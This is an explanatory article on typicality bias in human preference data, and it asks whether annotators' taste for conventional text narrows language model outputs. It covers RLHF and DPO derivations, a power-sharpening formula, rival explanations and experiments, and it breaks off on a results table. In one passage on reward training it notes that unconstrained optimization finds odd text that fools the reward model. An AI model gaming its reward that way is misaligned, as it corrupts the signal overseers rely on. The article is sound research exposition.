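# Typicality bias in human preference data and the sameness of language model outputs

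## How human choices between responses shape a language model

Developers train a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad phases. They first train it to predict text, using a vast amount of writing from the internet. Then they tune it into an assistant, partly by showing people, called annotators, several responses to the same request and recording which one they pick. Researchers call these records preference data. Tuned models are far more useful than untuned ones, but they also repeat themselves more, giving the same few answers to many requests for a joke, a poem or the name of a tree.

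One proposed cause of sameness in language model outputs is typicality bias, a tendency among annotators to prefer the more conventional of two equally good responses. If this bias exists, preference data favor conventional responses, and training on those data makes a model's outputs more alike. Researchers dispute how strong the bias is and how much it matters compared with other causes.

### From a prompt to a choice

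*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the request "Tell me a joke about coffee" to explain the problem. A base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, handles such a request badly because it just continues the text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then drifts into text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

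Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. The model still learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), but it now trains on requests followed by good answers and learns to imitate the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which set the pattern for later work, used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with example answers written by hired contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

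The fine-tuned model can now answer the coffee request several times, and the answers differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, one joke has the coffee filing a police report because it got mugged, another has a latte going to therapy with too much foam to deal with, and a third describes cold brew as coffee that took a gap year. The candidate set is the group of responses that an annotator sees side by side. The annotator in the example ranks the mugging joke first.

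InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time across all kinds of request. Other projects ask for graded judgments, for example on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Lambert notes that developers often reduce the grades to a winner and a loser before training.

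The record also shows only that the annotator preferred one response to the others on the screen. That response may still be wrong or unfunny. If all four candidates are puns, the annotator has no way to ask for something else.

Preference data is now often produced without human choices. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for training directly on preference pairs now come from a model judge, a language model that rates responses in place of a person. For Olmo 3, its fully open model, the Allen Institute for AI took the preferred responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family. The leading companies have not made public how they mix human and machine judgments. A theory about human taste therefore has to explain either how that taste reaches models through human data or how model judges came to share it.

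### From choices to a trained model

To learn from the choices, developers need a rule that connects them to a score. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score r, its reward, and the chance that response i beats response j depends only on the difference:

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the mugging joke has a reward of 1.2 and the latte joke has a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should pick the mugging joke. Equal rewards give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these numbers, so the annotators' choices determine only the differences between rewards.

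A reward model estimates these scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, training lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, and the correction is larger in the second case.

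The language model then practices against the reward model. It writes responses, receives scores, and shifts toward what scores well. Left alone, this process tends to find odd text that fools the reward model, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The full objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the model it started from, normally the fine-tuned one. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over responses written by π, of the logarithm of the response's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, and it is zero when the two models are the same. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref.

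This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a simpler training method:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

The size of that factor strongly affects diversity. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to tell the mugging joke and the latte joke, and their rewards differ by 1 as before. If β is 1, the tuned model tells them in a ratio of e to 1, or 73 to 27, which matches the annotators' split. If β is 0.1, the ratio is e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost never tells the latte joke, although more than a quarter of annotators preferred it.

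Training also amplifies small preferences. A reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of 52.5% against 47.5%, which few people would notice in a dataset. At β = 0.1, this gap again produces a 73 to 27 split. Real training moves the model toward this optimum but does not reach it exactly.

Rafailov and colleagues expected the KL penalty to preserve diversity and keep the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. In the formula, the original odds between two responses stay the same only if their rewards are exactly equal. Any systematic difference in reward, even one unrelated to quality, multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response.

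Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this solution, skips the separate reward model. Turning the formula around expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley-Terry model. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the current model orders wrongly. As Lambert points out, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one more steeply, and some of the freed probability may go to text that no annotator compared.

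SFT, reward-based training and DPO are all part of post-training, the steps that turn a base model into an assistant. Current post-training also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program supplies the reward without using human preferences.

### Measuring how typical a text is

To test for typicality bias, researchers need a measure of typicality. They usually use log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a text. The model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, so its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms.

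Summing and averaging token log-likelihoods can rank the same two texts in opposite orders. Suppose a short joke has 10 tokens, each with probability 0.2, and a long one has 30 tokens, each with probability 0.4. The sums are about −16 and −27, which ranks the short joke as more likely. The averages per token are about −1.6 and −0.9, which ranks the long joke as more likely. Averaging removes the sum's bias against long texts, but it can overrate a long text full of easily predicted filler.

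Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. The short joke has a perplexity of 5, as if the model had been choosing among 5 equally likely tokens at each step, and the long joke has a perplexity of 2.5. DPO uses the sum of the log-probabilities, while Zhang and colleagues use the per-token average in their test for typicality bias.

They use this proxy because a base model has learned to give high probability to the kind of text that people write, so a response with a high score resembles a lot of existing writing.

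A base model's log-likelihood is a reasonable proxy for typicality, and a better one than a tuned model's, which would already reflect annotators' choices. But log-likelihood is lower for garbled, ungrammatical or off-topic jokes as well as for original ones, so an annotator who merely dislikes nonsense will appear, on this measure, to prefer typical jokes.

Another difficulty is that "typical" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can describe a word or phrase that appears often in text. It can describe something close to a category's prototype, the example that best represents the category, as a robin represents birds better than a penguin does. It can also describe a text that carries about as much information as natural text does on average.

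Data in *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) show that word frequency and prototypicality can differ. Parikh asked 105 language models for one-word examples of 96 categories and compared the answers with word frequencies. In only 14 categories, the models' favorite answer was also the one with the highest word frequency. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but when the models had to name a vegetable, 92% of the answers were carrot and only 4 out of 828 were potato. More common words still tended to get more answers within a category, so frequency had some influence even though it did not determine the favorite.

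The information-based meaning of "typical" comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where a text's information content is its negative log-probability, so predictable text carries little information. The most probable outcome need not be a typical one. If a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence is not typical because nearly every real sequence contains some tails, usually around ten.

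Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, point out that a translation model's most probable output is often an empty string, and that searching for the most probable continuation of a story yields dull, generic prose. They had crowdworkers rate stories and summaries written by humans and by two small language models. The best-rated texts clustered near the average information content. The worst-rated stories tended to fall well below it, which means they were too predictable. Larger models may not fail in the same way, since weak models are prone to empty repetition when pushed toward their most probable output.

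Zhang and colleagues write that annotators prefer typical text, by which they mean text with a high log-likelihood under a base model. In Meister and colleagues' sense of the word, text with a very high log-likelihood is atypical, and readers should dislike it. Both could be right over different ranges of log-likelihood if readers like predictability up to a point and tire of it beyond that.

### Mode collapse and its proposed causes

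Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few responses even though many others would be acceptable. The name comes from statistics, where the mode of a distribution is its most common value. One example is a model that tells the mugging joke five times out of five. Always giving the boiling point of water as 100 degrees Celsius is not mode collapse, because that question has one good answer.

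In a recent measurement by Parikh, "oak" made up 95% of all answers when the 105 models had to name a tree. In an older survey of American undergraduates, 31% gave it as their first answer. The 95% figure pools all the models, but with a share that high, most individual models can't have varied their answers much.

Longer texts are harder to score because someone must decide when two stories count as the same. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticizes earlier work for setting a similarity threshold without first establishing how similar unrelated answers to the same prompt would be. Exact matching of single words avoids that problem, but the task is artificial. The pattern also appears in longer texts. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of about 1.1 million poems by 16 models, found that the models relied heavily on a small stock of words, opening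 phrases and rhymes, though they could also produce much rarer ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the collapse in output diversity to annotators. They argue that annotators favor familiar text even when it is no better, so training on their choices concentrates a model on its most typical answers. A rival explanation is that annotators choose conventional responses because those responses are clearer, more accurate or closer to what the user asked for. A third is that most of the diversity is lost at other points in training, such as when a model learns to imitate a narrow set of example answers, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found for one line of Olmo 3 models.

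## The view that annotators' taste for typical text narrows models

Researchers usually attribute mode collapse to the training algorithm. Some blame reward models that are too crude to represent many people's tastes, and others blame an optimization process that magnifies majority preferences. Zhang and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, accept that such causes exist but argue that the data contain a more basic one, annotators' taste for familiar text. They base their account of this taste on psychological research.

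Annotators' taste for typical text would help explain why models from rival companies give similar answers. In a blog post about the work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling the same joke when asked for one about coffee. Even if the companies hire different annotators and train in different ways, a taste that people generally share would push all their models toward similar answers. But the models also learned from much of the same internet text, and the shared joke may simply come from there. Under the hypothesis, the base model is already more likely to give some answers than others, and annotators' taste makes those answers more likely still.

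### A reward with two parts

Zhang and colleagues write the reward behind annotators' choices as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term, r_true, is the response's true utility, meaning how well it does the task. For a coffee joke, that covers whether it is funny and about coffee. The second term is the response's log-likelihood under the base model, multiplied by the typicality weight α. An α of zero means annotators are indifferent to typicality, while a positive α means the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

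A small α is hard to detect in individual choices. Suppose α is 0.1 and two jokes are equally funny, but the base model gives one of them ten times the probability of the other. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the more probable joke's reward is higher by 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23. About 56 in 100 annotators would pick that joke under the Bradley-Terry formula.

The last term, ε(x), is noise that depends only on the prompt. For instance, annotators might rate every answer to a cheerful request generously. This noise can't affect which answer they prefer, so it drops out of the mathematics below. The formula has no term for annotators' random disagreements about particular responses.

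The equation separates familiarity from usefulness. If most people really find a familiar joke funnier, their extra enjoyment arguably belongs in r_true, and the equation gives no way to decide how much of a preference for familiar text should count as usefulness.

### How the bias sharpens a model

The derivation starts from the exact solution for reward training with a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

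Putting the biased reward into the exponential splits it into three factors:

exp(r / β) = exp(r_true / β) · exp((α/β) log π_ref) · exp(ε / β)

The third factor is the same for every response to a given prompt. Z(x) contains it as well, so the two cancel. The middle factor is a power of the base probability, because exp(c log p) equals p^c:

exp((α/β) log π_ref) = π_ref^(α/β)

The solution already contains π_ref once, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. The result is

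π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "proportional to". The sharpening exponent γ is 1 when α is zero and greater than 1 whenever α is positive. It grows when annotators care more about typicality and when developers weaken the KL penalty.

An older paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treats this kind of training as updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In this view, typicality bias feeds the prior back in as if it were new evidence, so at γ = 2 the tuned model has counted the prior twice.

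Suppose two responses have equal true utility. If annotators have no typicality bias, tuning preserves the ratio of the responses' base probabilities at any value of β, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). If annotators do have the bias, tuning raises that ratio to the power γ, so a ratio of 2 becomes 4 at γ = 2 and 32 at γ = 5.

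Suppose a base model tells four equally good coffee jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Squaring these gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each square by 0.30 gives the probabilities at γ = 2. The same steps with fifth powers give the last column.

| Joke | Base model (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee gets mugged | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Latte in therapy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
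| Cold brew's gap year | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Error 404, coffee not found | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

If β is 0.1, the middle column corresponds to an α of 0.1 and the last column to an α of 0.4. A user who asks for a joke five times gets the same one every time in about 1% of cases with the base model and about 30% of cases at γ = 5.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that the optimum under a KL penalty gives some probability to every response that had any under the starting model, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But for users, a joke that turns up about once in 1,300 requests has effectively disappeared.

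### Why a perfect reward model would not help

A bigger reward model or more comparisons wouldn't remove typicality bias, though they could fix a collapse caused by a poor reward model. If typicality affects annotators' choices, a reward model that predicts those choices perfectly has to include that effect. With more comparisons from the same kind of annotator, developers could estimate the strength of the bias, α, more precisely, but they wouldn't reduce it. Optimizing that reward perfectly would then produce exactly the sharpened distribution. DPO is derived from the same solution and fitted to the same choices, so it inherits the bias too.

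"Perfect" here means perfect at predicting annotators' choices. A reward model that measured r_true would have no typicality term, but developers have no r_true data to train one on.

The argument is valid and shows that any positive α sharpens the optimal model to some degree. Zhang and colleagues also make the larger claim that the bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". Whether it does depends on how large α is relative to β and how much diversity is lost for other reasons.

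The bias matters most for requests such as a joke, a story or a baby name, where hundreds of answers may be about equally good. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker in such cases. Because annotators repeatedly break ties in the same direction, the model learns a consistent preference for typical answers. On a factual question, the true utility of the right answer is so much higher than that of the others that typicality hardly affects the outcome.

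Sharpening can be useful when there is only one right answer. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies the same power transformation as a way to improve answers in mathematics and coding. More sharpening raises the share of correct answers if they have, on average, a higher log-likelihood than the incorrect ones, and otherwise lowers it. A developer who tested a model only on mathematics might therefore see typicality bias as harmless or helpful, and miss that the model's jokes had become less varied.

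### Ties and near-ties

Exact ties in true utility are rare, but Zhang and colleagues say that approximate equality is enough for their argument. How close the utilities must be depends on β. In the four-joke example, with α and β both at 0.1, suppose the latte joke's true utility is 0.06 higher than the mugging joke's. Unbiased readers would prefer the latte joke about 51 or 52 times in 100. That difference cancels the mugging joke's advantage, so the tuned model produces the two equally often. If the difference is 0.3, which corresponds to 57 readers in 100 preferring the latte joke, the tuned model produces it about 11 times as often as the mugging joke.

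A model can collapse onto a better joke as easily as onto a more typical one. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely responses about 10^43 times as likely as the other. At that setting, almost any difference in reward produces collapse, even without typicality bias.

The two explanations differ on which joke should survive. If small differences in quality drive the collapse, it should be the joke that readers rate highest, even if the base model rarely produces it. If typicality drives the collapse, it should be the joke the base model produces most often. Repetition alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

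The formula also implies that a rare response becomes as likely as a common one only if its true utility is higher by (α + β) times the logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. Suppose the base model produces one joke a tenth as often as another, and β is 0.1. Without typicality bias, the rarer joke needs a utility advantage of 0.23, which means unbiased readers would prefer it about 56 times in 100. With α at 0.4, it needs an advantage of 1.15, or about 76 times in 100.

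### What a unit of likelihood is worth

The reward equation uses a single number, α, for every prompt and every level of typicality, so making a bizarre response slightly more conventional raises the reward as much as making a cliché slightly more clichéd. The story ratings that Meister and colleagues collected suggest otherwise, since readers gave their worst scores to stories that were too predictable.

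A curved relationship between reward and log-likelihood would change the prediction. Sharpening depends on the local slope, which is how much reward an annotator adds for a small increase in log-likelihood at a given point. Tuning sharpens the distribution where the slope is positive, as the theory says, but spreads probability out where readers start to tire of predictability, because the slope turns negative and the local exponent falls below 1. A model tuned on such readers' preferences would move away from both nonsense and cliché, toward text in between.

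Evidence from reward models also counts against a single α. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models' tendency to give higher scores to text that resembles the style of the language model they were built from. This bias is nonlinear, varies with the prompt and is mixed up with content, so the paper concludes that a simple global correction can't remove it. The bias in human annotators could be simpler. But developers train language models against reward models, so irregularities in the reward model's bias reach the final model either way.

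Response length causes a more serious problem. The derivation needs the log-likelihood of the whole response, because the KL penalty uses it, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α, at roughly 0.6, from the average log-likelihood per token. If annotators respond to the average, a response of T tokens gets an exponent of 1 + α/(βT), which shrinks toward 1 as responses get longer.

Two equally good jokes of 30 tokens each might have average log-likelihoods of −0.9 and −1.2 per token. If α is 0.57, the per-token reading gives the more typical joke a reward advantage of 0.17, and 54 annotators in 100 would choose it. The whole-response reading makes the advantage 30 times as large, and more than 99 in 100 would choose that joke. This is implausible for two equally funny jokes, so the per-token reading is much more believable. With β at 0.1, the per-token reading gives an exponent of 1.19, while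 the formula for γ would give 6.7. If the four jokes in the table had 30 tokens each, tuning would change their probabilities from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.43, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.08.

That is a small change. The effect is still in the same direction, and a lower β would enlarge it, but the published estimate of α doesn't imply the dramatic sharpening that seems to follow from putting the estimate directly into the formula.

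### The starting model and the end of training

The theory uses π_ref for two different things, the yardstick for typicality and the model that training starts from. They would be the same if preference training began with the base model, but it usually begins with the fine-tuned one, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. Keeping the two models separate gives

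π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · π_base(y | x)^(α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The bias still favors text to which the base model gives a high probability, but the outcome now depends on what fine-tuning did first. If fine-tuning had made the four jokes equally likely, at 0.25 each, an α equal to β would restore the base model's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The mugging joke would return to 0.4 instead of rising to 0.53 as it did in the table. If fine-tuning had already raised the mugging joke to 0.95, the bias could raise it only slightly further.

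Measurements suggest that supervised fine-tuning often causes much of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues' own tests included having Tulu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1 70B, continue poems. The diversity score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training with DPO. About 70% of the total drop came before any training on preference data. Each stage cut the score roughly in half, though, so their proportional effects were similar. Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage responsible varied even within the Olmo 3 family, with diversity collapsing during supervised fine-tuning in one line and during DPO in another.

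Imitating examples can narrow a model even when no one's taste plays a part. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers fitted thousands of small models to samples from an artificial language. Most of the models were more concentrated than the language, but those fitted to the fewest samples tended to be too spread out.

Real training may also miss the theoretical optimum, and the result can look much like the effect of typicality bias. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer with either 1 or 2. A program gave both answers the same reward, so α was zero by design, and the optimal model would have kept the base model's proportions. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored.

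No annotators were involved in the training, but someone who saw only the finished model might have blamed them for its repetition. Repetition of the base model's most likely output is therefore weak evidence for typicality bias.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to the goal of maximizing average reward. According to the paper, that goal steadily pushes the model toward few outcomes, and the KL penalty only opposes this push. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare successes receive more reward.

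*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for narrowing, on tasks where a response is either valid or invalid. The ideal model would produce only valid responses and keep the base model's variety among them, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. When β is small, even a slight gain in the share of valid responses outweighs any loss of variety, so training moves the model toward a few answers it can produce reliably. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

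A reward term that depends on log-likelihood can change diversity in real training, at least on simple tasks, and GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy supports this part of the typicality theory. For responses above a quality threshold, they subtract β log π_ref from the reward, up to a constant. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, this sets α to −β, which makes γ zero and all these responses equally likely. On the number task, many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often. In a test on open-ended chat requests, the average number of distinct responses rose from 3.9 to 4.1 with the usual KL penalty, which is within the margin of error, and to 4.6 with a different form of the penalty. A measure based on similarity of meaning barely changed. These results don't show whether human choices contain a term that depends on log-likelihood.

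### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues derived a method called verbalized sampling from their theory. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The user can also ask for responses from the tails of the distribution, such as only those with a probability below 0.10.

They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. That response is the mugging joke when the prompt requests one joke, but a varied set when it requests a set of jokes with probabilities. Ideally, the stated probabilities match what the base model learned. Their proof assumes that the model has already collapsed and, for simplicity, that it has only one response to each prompt.

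The method increases variety. When the prompt asked directly for a US state, 95% of the answers were California. With the method, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for each state, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often the states appear in a large collection of training text. Diversity scores for jokes, averaged across models, rose from 30.0 to 62.5.

Most of that gain came from asking for several jokes at once. A request for five jokes without probabilities already scored 58.8. Human raters saw a similar pattern when they scored how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 to 4 (most different). Pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with lists without probabilities and 3.01 with lists with probabilities. The probabilities added more for poems, where the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

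*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a simple request for all possible answers, or worse. When GPT-4o was asked simple questions and allowed up to 100 answers, the simple request covered 93% of the possible answers. Also asking for probabilities reduced this to 87%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 78%. With Llama 8B, asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92% to 94%.

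A simple explanation for why lists help is that a model writing five jokes in one response has the earlier jokes in its context and can avoid repeating them. If it gets five separate requests instead, it has no access to its other answers and may give the most likely one each time. Lists would help in this way whether that answer became the most likely because of biased annotators, narrow fine-tuning, a weak KL penalty or the base model itself.

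In the Tulu 3 experiment, verbalized sampling kept diversity at around 30 at every stage of post-training, including right after supervised fine-tuning, when direct requests scored 20.8. The model had not yet trained on preference data, so annotators' choices between responses could not have caused the narrowing that the method reversed at that stage. After DPO, the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, which is good evidence that tuned models can still produce many answers they rarely give. But the method also works on losses that preference data didn't cause, so its success doesn't show what caused a loss.

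## The view that conventional responses are preferred because they are better

On this view, preference data favor typical text because it serves readers better, so an annotator who picks the conventional response may be right. Someone who asks how to reset a router needs the steps in the usual order, with the names that appear in the router's menus. An original answer would take longer to follow and leave more room for mistakes. Jokes depend on convention too. The pun on "mugged" works because nearly every English speaker knows both meanings, and fewer people would understand a joke that relied on rarer knowledge.

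Some evidence suggests that probable answers tend to be correct. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whether the answers that models gave higher probability were more likely to be correct, using six benchmarks that included mathematics, medicine and coding. In most cases, a tuned model's more probable answers within a benchmark were more likely to be correct, and the link was strongest in mathematics.

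However, annotators compare answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the link between probability and correctness mostly disappeared. When Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each prompt, the correlation averaged about zero on every benchmark except one set of mathematics problems. The difference probably arises because easy questions get answers that are both probable and correct, which is little help in judging which of two answers to a hard question is right.

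A standard answer also differs from a probable text, because many differently worded solutions can reach the same result, and log-likelihood depends on the wording as well as the result. In the same study, taking the most frequent final answer among many solutions often worked better than giving extra weight to the more probable solutions. An annotator can therefore be right to trust the standard answer even if the probability of its wording doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

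Improbable text is often broken, so annotators' dislike of broken text can look like a preference for typical text. Suppose one pair in five contains a broken response, which is always the less typical of the two and always loses. If annotators choose at random in the other pairs, the more typical response still wins 60% of all comparisons.

### Why choices alone cannot settle it

Suppose 60 annotators in 100 prefer the joke about mugged coffee to the one about cold brew's gap year, and the base model gives the mugging joke ten times the probability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 to 40 split means a reward difference of about 0.41. In the equation that Zhang and colleagues use, this difference is the sum of a difference in true utility and a typicality bonus of α × 2.3 for the tenfold gap in probability. Many combinations add up to 0.41:

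| Typicality weight α | Bonus for typicality | Difference in true utility | Unbiased readers who would pick the mugging joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 60 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 54 in 100 |
| 0.176 | 0.41 | 0 | 50 in 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | −0.29 | 43 in 100 |

In the first row, the mugging joke is better and annotators have no bias. In the last row, it is worse and annotators prefer it only because it is familiar. All four rows predict that annotators will choose it 60 times in 100.

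More pairs of jokes don't help, because the same trade is available for all of them at once. Define

q(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Researchers can infer only differences in q from annotators' choices. One researcher can describe q as true quality plus a bias of size α, while another can set α to zero and call all of q quality, on the grounds that being conventional is part of being good. Both descriptions would fit equally well even with unlimited data of this kind, which statisticians call an identification problem.

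Both descriptions also give the same tuned model, because the exact solution to the training objective depends only on q. The disagreement is therefore about whether the model's concentration on typical answers is a fault, and fitting the choices better can't resolve it.

Recording which annotator made each choice solves only part of the problem. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator a separate bias toward some chosen attribute of the responses, such as length. They prove that, if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the choices determine how much the biases differ between annotators but not the average bias. For example, two annotators with biases of 0 and 0.2 would make the same choices as two with biases of 0.3 and 0.5 if the attribute were worth 0.3 less in true quality. They conclude that setting the average bias is a normative decision, about what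 the model ought to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns those wants into actions, sensibly or not. Any reward function can match the person's behavior if it is paired with the right planner. The annotator who picks the mugging joke might want familiar jokes and choose well, or want surprising ones and choose badly.

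Simplicity is a poor reason to assume that annotators have no bias, even though scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, and an α of zero seems simplest here. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations of human behavior are absurd. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed rules, and another describes a person who always wants to do exactly what they are doing. An explanation that captures ordinary human mistakes is more complex than either.

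### Information that could separate bias from quality

An independent measure of quality would help most in separating the effect of typicality from that of quality. Zhang and colleagues used correctness as such a measure. They estimated α from pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and found that annotators rated the more typical responses as more helpful. Matching on correctness removes one explanation, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness and organization. If typical answers are also clearer, the estimate of α includes the effect of that clarity.

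Human ratings of quality can themselves be biased. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) raises the possibility that annotators notice fewer factual errors in text with a confident tone, and that complex language makes a writer seem knowledgeable. If familiar wording also makes errors harder to notice, typical responses get correctness ratings that are too high. Comparing only responses with equal correctness ratings would then hide part of the bias toward typical responses.

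Researchers could instead vary typicality on purpose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that no analysis can separate the effects of two features that always occur together. If every unusual joke in a dataset is also hard to follow, researchers need to add unusual jokes that are clear and conventional jokes that are muddled.

A preference for typical responses is easiest to identify as a bias when there is a right answer. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) pairs an image that matches a written description with a more prototypical image that doesn't, so choosing the prototypical one is a mistake. Its six annotators were told to judge only the match and not to favor an image for looking common. Jokes, however, have no right answer, and annotators given those instructions may not choose as they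 normally would.

Researchers could also tell annotators that the joke they picked is among the most common coffee jokes online and ask whether they stand by it. Annotators who change their minds would be treating familiarity as a poor reason for their choice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and they see this as a possible starting point. But annotators might also switch just to seem sophisticated.

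Later behavior is better evidence of quality than a person's first choice between responses. A developer could check which joke people repeated to a friend, or whether someone who received the typical story came back for another. This would not isolate quality completely, since people may also repeat a joke because it is familiar, but it would show whether the first choice predicted any lasting value.

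### An attempt to build fair pairs

The most direct test would use pairs of stories that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to build such pairs for a study of model judges. They had Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write very short stories for twelve prompts. They kept only finished stories of at least 100 words and paired those of similar length.

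Another model, the base version of OLMo-2, scored how surprising each story was, using the negative of the average log-likelihood per token. When one story scores 0.77 higher than another, the geometric average of its token probabilities is a little under half the other's.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways to get a less predictable story:

- **Asking.** They added an instruction to write a response with a probability under 10%.
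- **Raising the temperature.** They raised the setting that controls how freely the model picks unlikely tokens from 1.0 to 1.3.
- **Selecting.** They generated ordinary stories and paired those that happened to differ in predictability. They chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half, since choosing the widest gaps would otherwise exaggerate them.

The two researchers then read four pairs from each method that had produced a gap, without knowing which story was which. They scored each story separately from 1 to 5 for coherence, completeness and fit to the prompt, and settled disagreements by discussion. They had decided in advance that the less predictable story in each pair had to score at least 3, and that the median score of those stories had to be at least 4.

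| Method | Average gap in surprise | Scores of stories meant to be less predictable | Scores of their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | −0.03 | not scored | not scored |
| Raising the temperature | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Selecting | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

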